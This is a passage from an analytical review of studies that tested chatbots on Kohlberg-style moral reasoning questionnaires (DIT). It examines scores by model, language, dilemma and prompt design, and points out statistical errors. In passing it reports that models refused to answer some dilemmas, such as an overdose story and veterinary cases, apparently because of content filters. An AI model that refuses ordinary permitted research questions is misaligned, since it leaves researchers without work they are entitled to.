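Three later studies tested newer chatbots, and their scores conflict. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas*, the 2025 preprint, reports DIT-2 scores from 18 to 72 for seven chatbots, along with results on a second test about professional ethics. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and got a score of 35, not far above chance. Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave DIT-2 ten times each to two versions of ChatGPT and two of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and got averages between 57 and 64. (This is Jiayu Han of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, not the psychologist who tested ChatGPT in 2023.)

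GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, took part in two of these studies. It scored 44 in one and 59.4 in the other.

The table gives all the scores. The last three rows are the 2023 results on the original dilemmas, for comparison.

| Study | Model | Test | Runs | P | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DIT-2 | probably 1 | 72 | 71.10 |
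| | Gemini Advanced | DIT-2 | probably 1 | 64 | 60.31 |
| | Gemini | DIT-2 | probably 1 | 58 | 52.11 |
| | Grok | DIT-2 | probably 1 | 48 | 47.98 |
| | GPT-4o | DIT-2 | probably 1 | 44 | 55.07 |
| | GPT-4 | DIT-2 | probably 1 | 44 | 46.53 |
| | GPT-3.5 | DIT-2 | probably 1 | 18 | 36.20 |
| Marjanović and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | DIT-1 | not stated | 35 | not reported |
| Han and Chua | ChatGPT 5 | DIT-2 | 10 | 63.8 | 64.25 |
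| | Claude 4 | DIT-2 | 10 | 63.0 | 65.84 |
| | ChatGPT 4o | DIT-2 | 10 | 59.4 | 57.94 |
| | Claude 4.1 | DIT-2 | 10 | 57.6 | 58.71 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | GPT-4 | DIT-1, five dilemmas | 48 per dilemma | 55.6 | not reported |
| | ChatGPT | DIT-1, five dilemmas | 48 per dilemma | 39.6 | not reported |
| | Llama2-Chat | DIT-1, five dilemmas | 48 per dilemma | 38.4 | not reported |

### Seven chatbots and two tests

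The 2025 preprint's abstract doesn't state how many times each chatbot took the test, but the scores suggest it was once. A DIT-2 respondent assigns 50 ranking points, ten for each of five stories. Each point that counts toward the P score adds 2 to it, so a single run always gives an even whole number. All seven P scores are even whole numbers. Averages of two runs would be odd about half the time, so all seven would be even only about once in 128 tries.

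A score from a single run can be misleading. If the DIT-2 stories have three or four postconventional items each, as the DIT-1 stories do, someone ranking at random would average between 25 and 33 over the five stories, with a standard deviation of about 10. GPT-3.5's score of 18 is low for random ranking, but not unusual. It may mean that GPT-3.5 preferred other kinds of item, or that it couldn't do the ranking properly. Luck is unlikely to explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 72 or Gemini Advanced's 64, which are far above the random average.

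GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the same share of their ranking points to principles, so their P scores are equal, but GPT-4o's N2 score is 8.5 points higher. N2 also takes the ratings into account, so GPT-4o must have separated postconventional from personal interest items more sharply when it rated them. GPT-4o is joint fifth on P and third on N2.

The second test was an Intermediate Concepts Measure (ICM), in a version for educational leaders. The University of Alabama's *About the Intermediate Concepts Measures (ICM)* places intermediate concepts between the basic moral schemas that the DIT is meant to detect and the detailed rules of a particular setting, such as a professional code. They resemble virtues such as honesty and courage. Researchers write a separate ICM for each group, such as dentists, army officers or adolescents, with dilemmas from that group's work or daily life. A respondent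 could do well on the DIT and poorly on an ICM, because someone might think about society in a principled way and still handle a problem at a school badly.

Gemini Advanced came first on the ICM with 0.90. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini tied at 0.86, GPT-4o and GPT-4 tied at 0.78, and Grok (0.61) and GPT-3.5 (0.32) scored lowest. The ranking is fairly close to the ranking by P score. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order, and it falls to about 0.72 without GPT-3.5. Grok is the main exception, because it beat GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the DIT-2 but scored well below them on the ICM.

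The agreement between the two tests makes it less likely that the DIT-2 order is pure luck, because a chatbot that got lucky on one questionnaire would be no more likely to do well on the other. But it's weaker evidence that both tests measure moral thinking. A model that follows long instructions poorly could do badly on both, as GPT-3.5 did, whatever its moral preferences. The pattern among the other chatbots is also weak, because there are only six of them, with two ties and one large reversal.

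### DeepSeek-R1 and the random baseline

Marjanović and colleagues, who used the prompt structure of Khandelwal and colleagues, list ten dilemmas, the six in DIT-1 and the four new ones. They say they added the new ones for "more qualitative analyses", which suggests the score of 35 comes from the original six.

Random ranking on those six dilemmas earns 29.2 on average, so DeepSeek-R1 was about 6 points above chance. How strongly this suggests a real preference depends on the number of runs, which the paper's description of the experiment omits. In a single run of the six dilemmas, random ranking would score 35 or more about three times in ten. If the researchers averaged 48 shuffled runs per dilemma, as in the earlier study, the gap would be much harder to attribute to luck.

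DeepSeek-R1 scored 29 in Chinese, but a single run of six dilemmas can't produce a score that rounds to 29. The nearest possible scores are 28.3 and 30. So the researchers either averaged several runs or counted some of the new dilemmas. A single run of all ten could produce 29, since it always gives a whole number. If they counted all ten, the baseline would be 30.8, and the English score would be only about 4 points above chance.

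They compare DeepSeek-R1's score of 35 with GPT-4's 55.68, which covers a different set of dilemmas. GPT-4 scored about the same on the original dilemmas alone, so the gap is still about 20 points.

Their conclusions from the score are more doubtful. They say that it suggests moral reasoning "somewhere between self-preservation and social convention", as if a low P score meant selfishness and a middling one meant convention. But the score only shows that DeepSeek-R1 gave about a third of its ranking points to postconventional items. The other two schema scores would show whether the rest went to convention or to self-interest, but the paper doesn't report them.

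Its descriptions of the reasoning chains don't help either. In one passage, DeepSeek-R1 puts professional fidelity and responsibility to society ahead of kindness and autonomy in both English and Chinese. In a later passage, it puts personal trust above professional duty in English. The first description fits the maintaining norms schema and the second is closer to personal interest, so readers can't tell which schema the missing points went to.

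Marjanović and colleagues also infer that the ability to reason at length doesn't lead a model to prefer universal principles. A fair test would compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built from the same base model. They make that comparison for safety but not for the DIT. GPT-4 comes from another company and was trained differently, so comparing its higher score with DeepSeek-R1's can't isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is still a counterexample to the idea that any capable model will score well. They rank it alongside o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, yet it scored closer to chance than Llama2-Chat did in 2023.

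### Ten runs each in August 2025

Han and Chua ran their experiment within the last week of August 2025 to reduce the chance of updates changing the chatbots partway through. For each story, they used three prompts, asking in turn for the decision, the ratings and the ranking. With five stories, ten runs and four chatbots, this produced 600 responses.

ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4 had the highest P scores, 63.8 and 63.0, and the difference between them isn't statistically significant. Both scored significantly higher than ChatGPT 4o (59.4) and Claude 4.1 (57.6). The type indicator didn't distinguish the chatbots, because every run of each one fell into type 7, the highest of the center's seven types, which is for respondents who clearly prefer the postconventional schema.

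Small changes in a chatbot's answers can produce the differences between versions. Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 points lower than Claude 4, and a chatbot's score drops 6 points if it stops ranking a postconventional item second on just one of the five stories. Repeating the test can show that the drop is reliable on those five stories, but not that it would appear on others. Han and Chua suggest that Claude 4.1 had more frequent alignment adjustments (changes to make its behaviour fit what its developers want), which may have made it less able to reason consistently. Their experiment doesn't test this, and a slight change in how Claude 4.1 read one story would explain the result just as well.

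For each of the four chatbots, the three average schema scores add up to exactly 100. Claude 4, for example, gave 20.6 percent of its points to personal interest items, 16.4 to maintaining norms and 63.0 to postconventional items. M items, which sound grand but mean nothing, count towards no schema, so ranking just one of them fourth in a single run would have reduced a chatbot's total to 99.8. If the scorers followed the usual method, then, none of the chatbots ranked an M item in any of the 200 sets of rankings. But Han and Chua never mention M items, and the scores would also total 100 if they were calculated as shares of only the points given to the three schemas. If the chatbots did avoid M items, that would count in the test's favour, because it would mean they weren't just picking whatever sounded grand.

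The paper contradicts itself on personal interest scores, which is one reason to be cautious about its details. According to the text, ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher than both Claude models, but in the tables it scored lower, at 14.8 against 20.6 for Claude 4 and 22.4 for Claude 4.1. The tables are probably right, because an earlier paragraph gives the same order.

The other problem is the spread between runs. Eight of the 12 standard deviations for the schema scores are impossible for ten whole-number scores, although all 12 are possible for five. For instance, the paper reports an average of 20.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14 for Claude 4 on personal interest, which ten whole numbers can't produce. Five single runs don't fit either, because each run's score would be an even number and five even numbers can't average 20.6. Han and Chua may have averaged the ten runs in pairs before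 calculating the spread, which would fit the figures. In that case, single runs varied about 1.4 times as much as reported. The averages would be unaffected, but the significance tests would need redoing if they used the same five values.

Han and Chua also say that the chatbots' developmental patterns parallel those of people. They tested no people and didn't compare their results with human scores, so the paper gives no evidence for this. Similar scores from four chatbots also don't show a pattern of development.

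### Two scores for GPT-4o

GPT-4o scored 44 in one study and 59.4 in the other, a difference about as large as the gap between college students and graduates in some human surveys. Both studies used DIT-2, so the choice of test can't explain the difference. Han and Chua describe the moral development of chatbots as unexplored and cite none of the earlier DIT studies, so they don't discuss the lower score.

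The score of 44 probably reflects a difference in the model or the procedure rather than chance, even though it probably comes from a single run. In Han and Chua's experiment, GPT-4o's P score had a standard deviation of 2.88, or about 4 for single runs if they did average in pairs. Even with a standard deviation of 4, a run of 44 would be nearly four standard deviations below their mean.

The model itself may have changed. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times without changing its name, and the 2023 results show that an update can affect scores, since ChatGPT's fell by almost five points in seven months. A 15-point rise would be much larger, though. The interface may also have made a difference. A chat app adds hidden instructions and may draw on earlier conversations, while a researcher who connects to the model directly can avoid both and control how random its answers are. Han and Chua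 don't say which they used. Their three-step prompt could have had an effect too, because the chatbot had already chosen an action and rated the items before it ranked them. In the 2023 experiment, Tanmay and colleagues put all three questions in one prompt.

The other OpenAI models' scores are some evidence against an explanation that applies only to GPT-4o. GPT-4 scored 44 in the 2025 preprint but 55.6 on the original dilemmas in 2023. GPT-3.5 scored 18 in the preprint, whereas ChatGPT, which ran on a model of the same generation, scored 39.6. These two gaps are less informative because the tests differed, but all three OpenAI models scored lower in the preprint than their nearest counterparts did elsewhere, which looks more like a difference in procedure than a change in one model. The procedure can't have lowered every score, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested in the same preprint, got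 the highest score in the table.

GPT-4o's N2 scores are much closer, at 55.07 and 57.94. For N2 to be so similar while P differs by 15 points, GPT-4o's ratings must have favoured postconventional items over personal interest ones more strongly in the preprint than in Han and Chua's experiment. So the studies differ mainly in which four items GPT-4o ranked highest. The similar N2 scores could be a coincidence, but they are a reason to report both P and N2, because someone who saw only N2 would think the studies had replicated each other.

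Researchers could separate most of these causes by giving one dated snapshot of GPT-4o both sets of prompts, several times each. Until someone does that, a single published P score for a chatbot could easily differ by 15 points from what another competent team would find.

### Do newer or larger models score higher?

The later scores only partly fit the general rise with size and recency that Tanmay and colleagues saw in 2023.

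Comparisons within one study are the safest, because the procedure is the same for every model. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4 scored far above GPT-3.5, but the newer GPT-4o had the same P score as GPT-4. Gemini Advanced beat Gemini by 6 points, or three ranking points out of 50. In Han and Chua's experiment, ChatGPT 5 scored 4.4 points above ChatGPT 4o, but Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 below Claude 4. Across studies, the scores of the three Claude models fall from 72 to 63.0 to 57.6. This is weak evidence of a trend, because GPT-4o's score differs between studies by more than the whole decline.

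The effect of size is harder to judge because companies rarely disclose how large their models are. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception, with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion at a time. Llama2-Chat has 70 billion. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower than Llama2-Chat on the original dilemmas, although Llama2-Chat was tested on one fewer dilemma.

Scores probably improve with capability until a model can keep track of 12 items and rank them by content, which GPT-3 couldn't do. Beyond that point, more capable models don't reliably score higher, and differences in training and procedure seem to matter more. The evidence is thin, because no study has tested a series of models that differ only in size.

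The newest models with a known score are ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.1, both from August 2025. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a DIT result for a model released in 2026. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) uses Kohlberg's theory, but it has other language models assign a stage to free-text answers on six dilemmas, including Heinz and the trolley problem. This produces a stage for each answer, not a P score, so the results can't be added to the table.

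## Does the score change with the language of the test?

The 2023 scores came from English prompts, although most of the models could read and write other languages. In the first multilingual study of language models to use Kohlberg's theory, Khandelwal and colleagues later gave the same nine dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. The scores varied moderately by language for GPT-4 and a great deal for the other two, and they were lowest in Hindi and Swahili.

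Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the models' moral reasoning is much worse in those two languages. But some of the lowest scores come from models that could hardly complete the questionnaire, and weak Hindi alone doesn't explain GPT-4's results.

### Three models in six languages

The researchers translated the dilemmas and instructions with Google's translation service. Native speakers of the five languages suggested stylistic changes to one or two words per dilemma and confirmed that the translations preserved the meaning. As a further check, the researchers translated the texts back into English. They used 48 shuffled prompts per dilemma, as in the English study, and translated the answers into English before scoring them.

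The researchers had planned to include Arabic, but ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat kept reaching the limit of 4,000 tokens (the short chunks in which models process text) before finishing their answers. Hindi also takes more tokens than English, so they raised its limit from 2,000 to 4,000. They dropped Hindi for Llama2-Chat, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time.

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
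|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.68 | 48.09 | 48.90 |
| Spanish | 54.12 | 51.18 | 40.72 |
| Russian | 53.27 | 42.27 | 40.62 |
| Chinese | 49.44 | 45.26 | 36.24 |
| Swahili | 47.43 | 39.12 | 30.25 |
| Hindi | 42.39 | 25.63 | not tested |
| Random baseline | 30.56 | 30.56 | 30.56 |

Two of these P scores contain mistakes. ChatGPT has no Hindi score for the prisoner dilemma, and its Hindi average counts the blank as zero. Its average over the other eight dilemmas is 28.83. Llama2-Chat's nine Russian scores average 39.62, a point lower than the published figure.

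Even after the correction, ChatGPT's Hindi score is below 31.25, the random baseline for those eight dilemmas. Llama2-Chat's Swahili score is also at chance. Khandelwal and colleagues describe ChatGPT's moral reasoning in Hindi as centred on personal interest, but a score at chance is little evidence of its preferences, as was the case with GPT-3's score in English.

GPT-4 scored above 40 in every language, a score that Khandelwal and colleagues place in the adult range. But it scored 13 points lower in Hindi than in English, which is about one standard deviation for the graduate students Rest's group tested in 1999.

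Khandelwal and colleagues tested for significance on each dilemma separately, not on these averages. They compared each language with English using a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether scores in one group of runs tend to be higher than in another. The strongest differences were on Heinz, followed by the newspaper story. GPT-4's scores on Rajesh and Auroria didn't differ significantly between languages. The researchers also report no significant differences for any model on Webster or the prisoner, but their table marks ChatGPT's Chinese score on the prisoner (40.00, against 20.83 in English) as significantly different.

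The researchers made 125 such comparisons and mention no correction for the number. About six would look significant by chance even if language had no effect. The overall order is more convincing than any single result, because all three models scored lower in Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese, and the two models tested in Hindi had their lowest scores in that language.

### Different verdicts with similar scores

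The P score isn't based on the verdict, so the language can change one without changing the other. GPT-4 scored only 2.4 points lower in Russian than in English, but its verdicts differed from the English ones more in Russian than in any other language. Llama2-Chat's verdicts also differed most in Russian, while ChatGPT's Russian and English verdicts were quite similar.

All three models gave similar verdicts in English and Spanish. They also agreed across languages that the manager should hire the minority applicant in Webster and that Auroria should share its technology. Their verdicts on the student protest varied a lot. GPT-4 was the most consistent overall, while ChatGPT often answered "can't decide", especially in languages with plenty of training text.

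So a P score that stays about the same across languages doesn't guarantee that users will get the same advice in each. Khandelwal and colleagues present the verdicts in colour-coded charts without significance tests, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

### Unfinished answers and weak language ability

The scores give some idea of how many answers were missing. A P score for a single run on one dilemma is always a multiple of 10, which limits the possible averages for a given number of runs. ChatGPT's English averages are all possible with 46 to 48 usable answers. Eight of its nine Swahili averages are possible only with 25 to 32. Five of its eight Hindi averages are multiples of 10, which would be very unlikely with dozens of answers but is common with one or two. ChatGPT's Hindi score therefore probably comes from a few answers per dilemma.

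GPT-4 lost answers too, since its Hindi average on the newspaper story is consistent with only 25 usable answers out of 48. Missing answers don't necessarily lower an average, because the researchers could leave them out. But the remaining answers may be unusual, and a model that often fails to finish may also rank the items badly when it does finish. Publishing the number of usable answers and repeating the test with a much higher token limit would show how much the missing answers affect the scores.

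Weak language ability is the other obvious explanation. Models have seen far less Hindi and Swahili than English, and Llama2-Chat sometimes replied in English to prompts in Swahili and even Chinese. The order of the scores broadly fits this explanation, but the two models tested in both Hindi and Swahili did worse in Hindi, even though Khandelwal and colleagues class it as having more resources for training. The token limit may be the reason, since it caused more trouble in Hindi.

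GPT-4's scores fell more on the five original stories than on the four new ones when the test was given in Hindi or Chinese instead of English. In Hindi, it dropped 20.4 points on the originals and 4.4 on the new ones. In Chinese, it dropped 11.5 points on the originals and not at all on the new ones. Poor language skills should have hurt it on both sets. GPT-4 may have had an advantage on the original stories in English because it had read about them, and lost some of that advantage in translation. ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat don't show this pattern, and mostly dropped more on the new stories.

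Researchers could measure comprehension by asking factual questions about each story in the language of the test. The DIT's own checks would also help. If a model picks more M items in Hindi, or its ratings contradict its rankings more often, its low score probably reflects poor comprehension. Khandelwal and colleagues don't report these checks.

### Translation for models and for people

Machine translation could also distort the test, especially its items. Rest wrote them as fragments that only hint at a line of thought, so a translation can keep the literal meaning but lose the hint, or spell out what the original left unsaid. The answers are unlikely to be the main problem, because the prompt asks for the numbers of the ranked items, and translation doesn't change those.

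Researchers usually take more care when they translate the DIT for human participants. For the Romanian version of DIT-2 in *Moral Distress in Ethical Dilemmas*, two bilingual researchers translated the text, checked it by translating it back, and gave it to three experts in bioethics and medical education. They also adapted some terms to Romanian healthcare and law. *The influence of moral reasoning on adolescent decision-making and stress responses* uses a Chinese version of DIT-2. One of the test's original developers supervised its translation, linguistic review and cultural validation.

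Even a good translation doesn't prove that scores mean the same thing in two languages. Researchers also need to test for measurement invariance, which means that the questions relate to the underlying trait in the same way in different groups. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* cites such tests of the bDIT across sex, political affiliation and religion, but doesn't mention language. Khandelwal and colleagues gave their translations only to models, so nobody knows what Hindi or Swahili speakers would score on them.

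An easy control would be to give GPT-4 the English texts already produced by translating the dilemmas back. A score of about 42 on the version that had been through Hindi would make translation the likely cause of the lower score, while a score of about 56 would make that explanation much less plausible.

### Do models absorb local values?

Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that models learn the values of each language's speakers from texts in that language, at least when there is enough text. They use a map based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, which places Russia far from the English-speaking countries and Spain closer. This fits GPT-4's verdicts. But the map also places Russia near China, and the researchers report that the models' Russian and Chinese verdicts differ significantly. They explain this by saying that the two countries fall on opposite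 sides of a diagonal line that roughly marks off the values favoured in models' answers. With so few languages, it's too easy to find a line that fits. They also place Spanish in Catholic Europe, although most Spanish speakers live in Latin America.

If models had low P scores in Hindi because they absorbed Hindi speakers' values, we would expect Hindi speakers to give little weight to postconventional concerns. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, collected human judgments in six languages on dilemmas based partly on DIT stories. Hindi and Arabic speakers gave particular weight to people's rights, a typical postconventional concern. A model that had absorbed this concern would, if anything, score higher in Hindi. This is only indirect evidence, since the participants were online crowdworkers and didn't take the DIT, but it suggests that local values didn't cause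 the low scores.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models against the same human judgments. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. People's choices between the two actions in each dilemma were split almost evenly, so a model that always chose the same action would score about 0.33. The Hindi result therefore looks more like a failure to respond to the dilemmas than a sign of different values. Farid and colleagues also found few links between the models' decisions and the moral values that people reported in each language, and none in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

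They go too far in saying that these data rule out translation as the main explanation. People judged the dilemmas in their own languages, but Kumar and Jurgens created the dilemmas in English and translated them by machine, with manual checks.

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) measured moral foundations, which are concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and found that the effect of language depended on the model. This is another difficulty, because values learned from the same language should push models in a similar direction, unless differences in training outweigh them.

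### DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese

DeepSeek-R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. The Chinese score is about chance level if it covers the six original dilemmas. The six-point gap is almost the same as GPT-4's, so it needs no explanation specific to a Chinese model.

The text of DeepSeek-R1's answers changes with the language of the test. Marjanović and colleagues found that the model often referred to China and its policies when answering in Chinese. The Auroria story concerns two invented countries, but DeepSeek-R1 began by describing China's commitment to "a community with a shared future for mankind". It then recommended sharing the technology, as the other three models did in every language, so the references to China need not have changed the verdict.

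They could come from Chinese texts in general or from training on how to handle political subjects. On a separate set of cultural questions, DeepSeek-R1 often skipped its reasoning chain in Chinese. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) includes an answer about the value of art that has an empty reasoning block followed by praise for socialist core values and the Communist Party. The answer looks more like a trained response than one DeepSeek-R1 reached by considering the question.

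*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) offers some support for this reading. In Mandarin, DeepSeek rated conduct in dilemmas about institutions as less acceptable than four Western models did (2.36 against 2.84 on average), but rated conduct in personal dilemmas as more acceptable (2.12 against 1.79). The study attributes this to content moderation in DeepSeek's Mandarin training, since generally stricter values should have made it stricter on both kinds of dilemma. However, the difference on personal dilemmas was much smaller in a second experiment with different model versions and stories, so the evidence is only suggestive.

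### Separating the question from the answer

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, used a design that could settle part of the dispute. They gave nine models stories about everyday moral conflicts in English or Chinese and told them to reason in the same language or the other one. On 847 stories from Reddit, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of people judged to be in the wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5. The ratio was similar on 1,048 Chinese dilemmas. It also held when the researchers translated the Reddit stories with Google Translate instead, so poor translation can't be the whole explanation.

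The language of the story still matters. Changing it flipped individual verdicts about as often as changing the reasoning language did, but more of those flips cancelled each other out. The instruction to reason in Chinese also told the model to think as a native Chinese speaker, which may have encouraged role-play. Asking models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it.

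Li and colleagues found that models mostly kept the same moral priorities in English and Chinese but applied them more leniently in Chinese. This would explain how verdicts can change while P scores stay much the same, as GPT-4's did in Russian, though the study did not test Russian.

The same design would work for the DIT. A researcher could give GPT-4 a Hindi dilemma and ask for the answer in English, then do the reverse. If the score recovered when GPT-4 answered the Hindi dilemma in English, the problem would be producing Hindi, or running out of tokens while doing so. If the score recovered only with an English dilemma, the problem would be the translation or GPT-4's understanding of it.

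### People judging in a foreign language

People's moral verdicts can depend on language too. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when using a foreign language. They attributed this to weaker emotional reactions. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found the effect when saving the five meant pushing a man off a footbridge but not when it meant diverting a trolley. Emotions were weaker in both cases, so the researchers proposed that a foreign language makes moral and social norms harder to recall. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, a meta-analysis found a very small effect, and only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim.

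These findings are a poor guide to the P scores because the human studies measure verdicts, which don't affect the P score. It's also unclear what would count as a foreign language for a model. If English is the closest thing it has to a native language, the human findings would suggest more concern with overall outcomes in Hindi. Farid and colleagues found the opposite for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose reasoning emphasised duties in Hindi and outcomes in the other five languages.

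Kirova, Tang and Conway found in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* (2023) that proficiency and comprehension affected Russian speakers' results when they were tested in English. A researcher would want to know how well a person understood the dilemmas before describing their morals, and should ask the same about a model.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Nobody appears to have published DIT scores in several languages for a model newer than DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Other tests suggest that the strongest models now have much less trouble giving a sensible moral answer in Hindi or Swahili. Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025), in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, asked five models 100 moral questions in each of six languages, including these two. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.99 out of 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.98, so their average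 scores could hardly have varied between languages.

But the questions were simple, such as whether you should always tell the truth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own, as 1, 3 or 5. A model could get full marks in both English and Hindi while ranking very different considerations first. The results make it less likely that weak language ability is a problem for the best recent models, but they don't show whether those models' P scores would still differ between languages.

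The gap is still large among smaller models. Farid and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, including the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families from 2026, and found that they did far worse in Hindi than in English. Li and colleagues also found wide differences between models. On average, changing either language shifted the share of people judged to be in the wrong by less than 3 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, while changing the reasoning language shifted it by more than 20 points for Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

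## How much does the score depend on the dilemma, the order of the items and the prompt?

Scores also vary within a single language, and the choice of dilemma changes them most. In English, GPT-4 averaged 87.14 on the newspaper story and 30.65 on the prisoner story. This 56-point gap is wider than the one between junior high school students and graduate students in the surveys that Tanmay and colleagues cite.

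The table gives the English scores published by Khandelwal and colleagues, starting with the dilemma on which the three models did best on average.

| Dilemma | Random baseline | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timmy | 33.3 | 67.78 | 71.04 | 67.78 |
| Newspaper | 25 | 87.14 | 53.33 | 47.67 |
| Rajesh | 33.3 | 41.22 | 61.46 | 68.57 |
| Monica | 33.3 | 63.81 | 45.96 | 60.26 |
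| Students | 33.3 | 56.52 | 55.83 | 52.75 |
| Auroria | 33.3 | 50.29 | 56.52 | 51.28 |
| Heinz | 25 | 64.00 | 45.74 | 46.47 |
| Webster | 33.3 | 39.75 | 22.13 | 28.06 |
| Prisoner | 25 | 30.65 | 20.83 | 17.23 |

For these three models, the score depends much more on the dilemma than on the model. The models' overall averages are within 8 points of each other, while the averages for the dilemmas range from 22.9 (prisoner) to 68.9 (Timmy). Different baselines explain only 8 of those 46 points.

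Tanmay and colleagues say that no model did better than random ranking on the Webster or prisoner stories. That slightly understates GPT-4's result, which was about six points above the random baseline on both, but ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat were below the baseline. On the prisoner story, the models favoured maintaining norms items. On Webster, they favoured personal interest items, even though they all answered that the manager should hire the minority applicant. Khandelwal and colleagues call this rather underdeveloped moral reasoning. But the manager's difficulty in that story is his customers' prejudice, so items about how people will react may look the most relevant.

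If a model consistently ranks another item first in place of a postconventional one, its score falls by up to 40 points on that dilemma and 4.4 points on the average of nine. This could explain why GPT-4 scored at least 20 points below the other two models on Rajesh. For example, one item for that story is whether a local law forbids eating meat, and a model that always ranked it first would score badly. Item-by-item rankings would show whether GPT-4 consistently ranked such an item first.

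Neither of these studies gives human averages for single dilemmas, and the published norms cover whole tests, so we can't tell whether people's scores vary as much from story to story. If graduate students also average about 30 on the prisoner story, GPT-4's low score is due to the story, in which the law is an obvious consideration, but if they average 55, it is due to GPT-4. Tanmay and colleagues conclude that the models have important gaps in their understanding, but they can't know this without human averages for each dilemma.

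In *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, Choi, Han and colleagues tested the bDIT for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups answer an item differently despite having the same overall level of moral reasoning. Researchers could use the same analysis to check whether a model earns its points on the same stories as students with the same total score.

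### Choosing by position

GPT-3 tends to pick the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, so its score depends on the order of the items. In the order Tanmay and colleagues print the Auroria items, these positions hold questions about whether clean energy is a human right, whether pollution will reach Auroria, whether Auroria would be breaking international norms, and whether its president will be re-elected. Only the first looks postconventional, so ranking the four in that order scores 40 points. If the first and last swapped places, ranking the same positions in the same order would score 10.

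Shuffling gives every item the same chance of appearing in each position, so a respondent who ranks items purely by position has the same expected score as one who ranks them at random. This is why GPT-3 scored close to the baseline.

The 48 prompts for each dilemma use only eight orderings of the items. Scores from random rankings of a single dilemma have a standard deviation of 21 to 23 points, so a respondent that chose items only by position would typically still be 7 or 8 points from the baseline after averaging over eight random orderings. Averaging over nine dilemmas reduces this error to about 2.6 points. With twelve orderings, each moving every item along by one place, every item would appear once in every position, and a respondent choosing by position would average exactly the baseline.

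Even perfect shuffling balances position bias without removing it. Suppose a model would score 80 based on content alone, but position determines its rankings in half of its runs. On a dilemma with a baseline of 33.3, it will average about 57, the same as a model that ignores position but has a milder preference for principles. Differences between runs can help distinguish the two. GPT-4's runs varied mainly because of the shuffling, so the order of the options affected its rankings, though the published plots don't separate the order of the items from the order of the verdicts.

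Han and Chua used the same prompts in all ten runs. If the items were always in the same order, a chatbot with a position bias would repeat it every time and appear consistent. They call Claude 4 the most consistent of their four chatbots, but without shuffling the items they can't say how much of that consistency comes from the items' content.

### Missing answers

A model's average score also depends on which stories are included, even if its answers stay the same. GPT-4's average over nine stories is 55.68. Without the prisoner story, on which it scored 25 points below that, the average rises to 58.81. Without the newspaper story instead, the average falls to 51.75, just below the range that Tanmay and colleagues cite for graduate students.

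PaLM-2's average of 52.24 is inflated because the model gave no answer on the prisoner story. If it had scored between 17 and 31 there, like the three models in the table, its average over nine stories would have been 48 to 50. PaLM-2 also has no score for the doctor story, which leaves only four of the six original dilemmas. Under the rules that Rest's group published in 1997, a person who left out two of the six would have no valid score.

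Models skip some stories more than others. Most didn't answer the doctor story, which is about a fatal overdose, and Tanmay and colleagues presume that content filters stopped them. The problem seems to have eased since then, because Han and Chua got all 600 responses from their chatbots in 2025, including those to DIT-2's version of the story. But when Huang (2026) tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, some companies' models refused two veterinary dilemmas, so Huang had to analyse those separately.

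Some lost runs can only be inferred from the averages. Every usable run gives a multiple of 10, so GPT-4's average of 50.29 on Auroria is possible with 35 usable runs but not with any number from 36 to 48. The same calculation for all nine stories shows that GPT-4's English score is based on at most 382 of the 432 planned runs. If GPT-4 failed more often with some orderings than with others, the orderings were no longer balanced across the usable runs.

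GPT-3's shortened prompt left out the ratings, so the model did not have to consider each item separately before choosing four. This makes its score less directly comparable with GPT-4's, even though both appear in the same table.

### Runs and respondents

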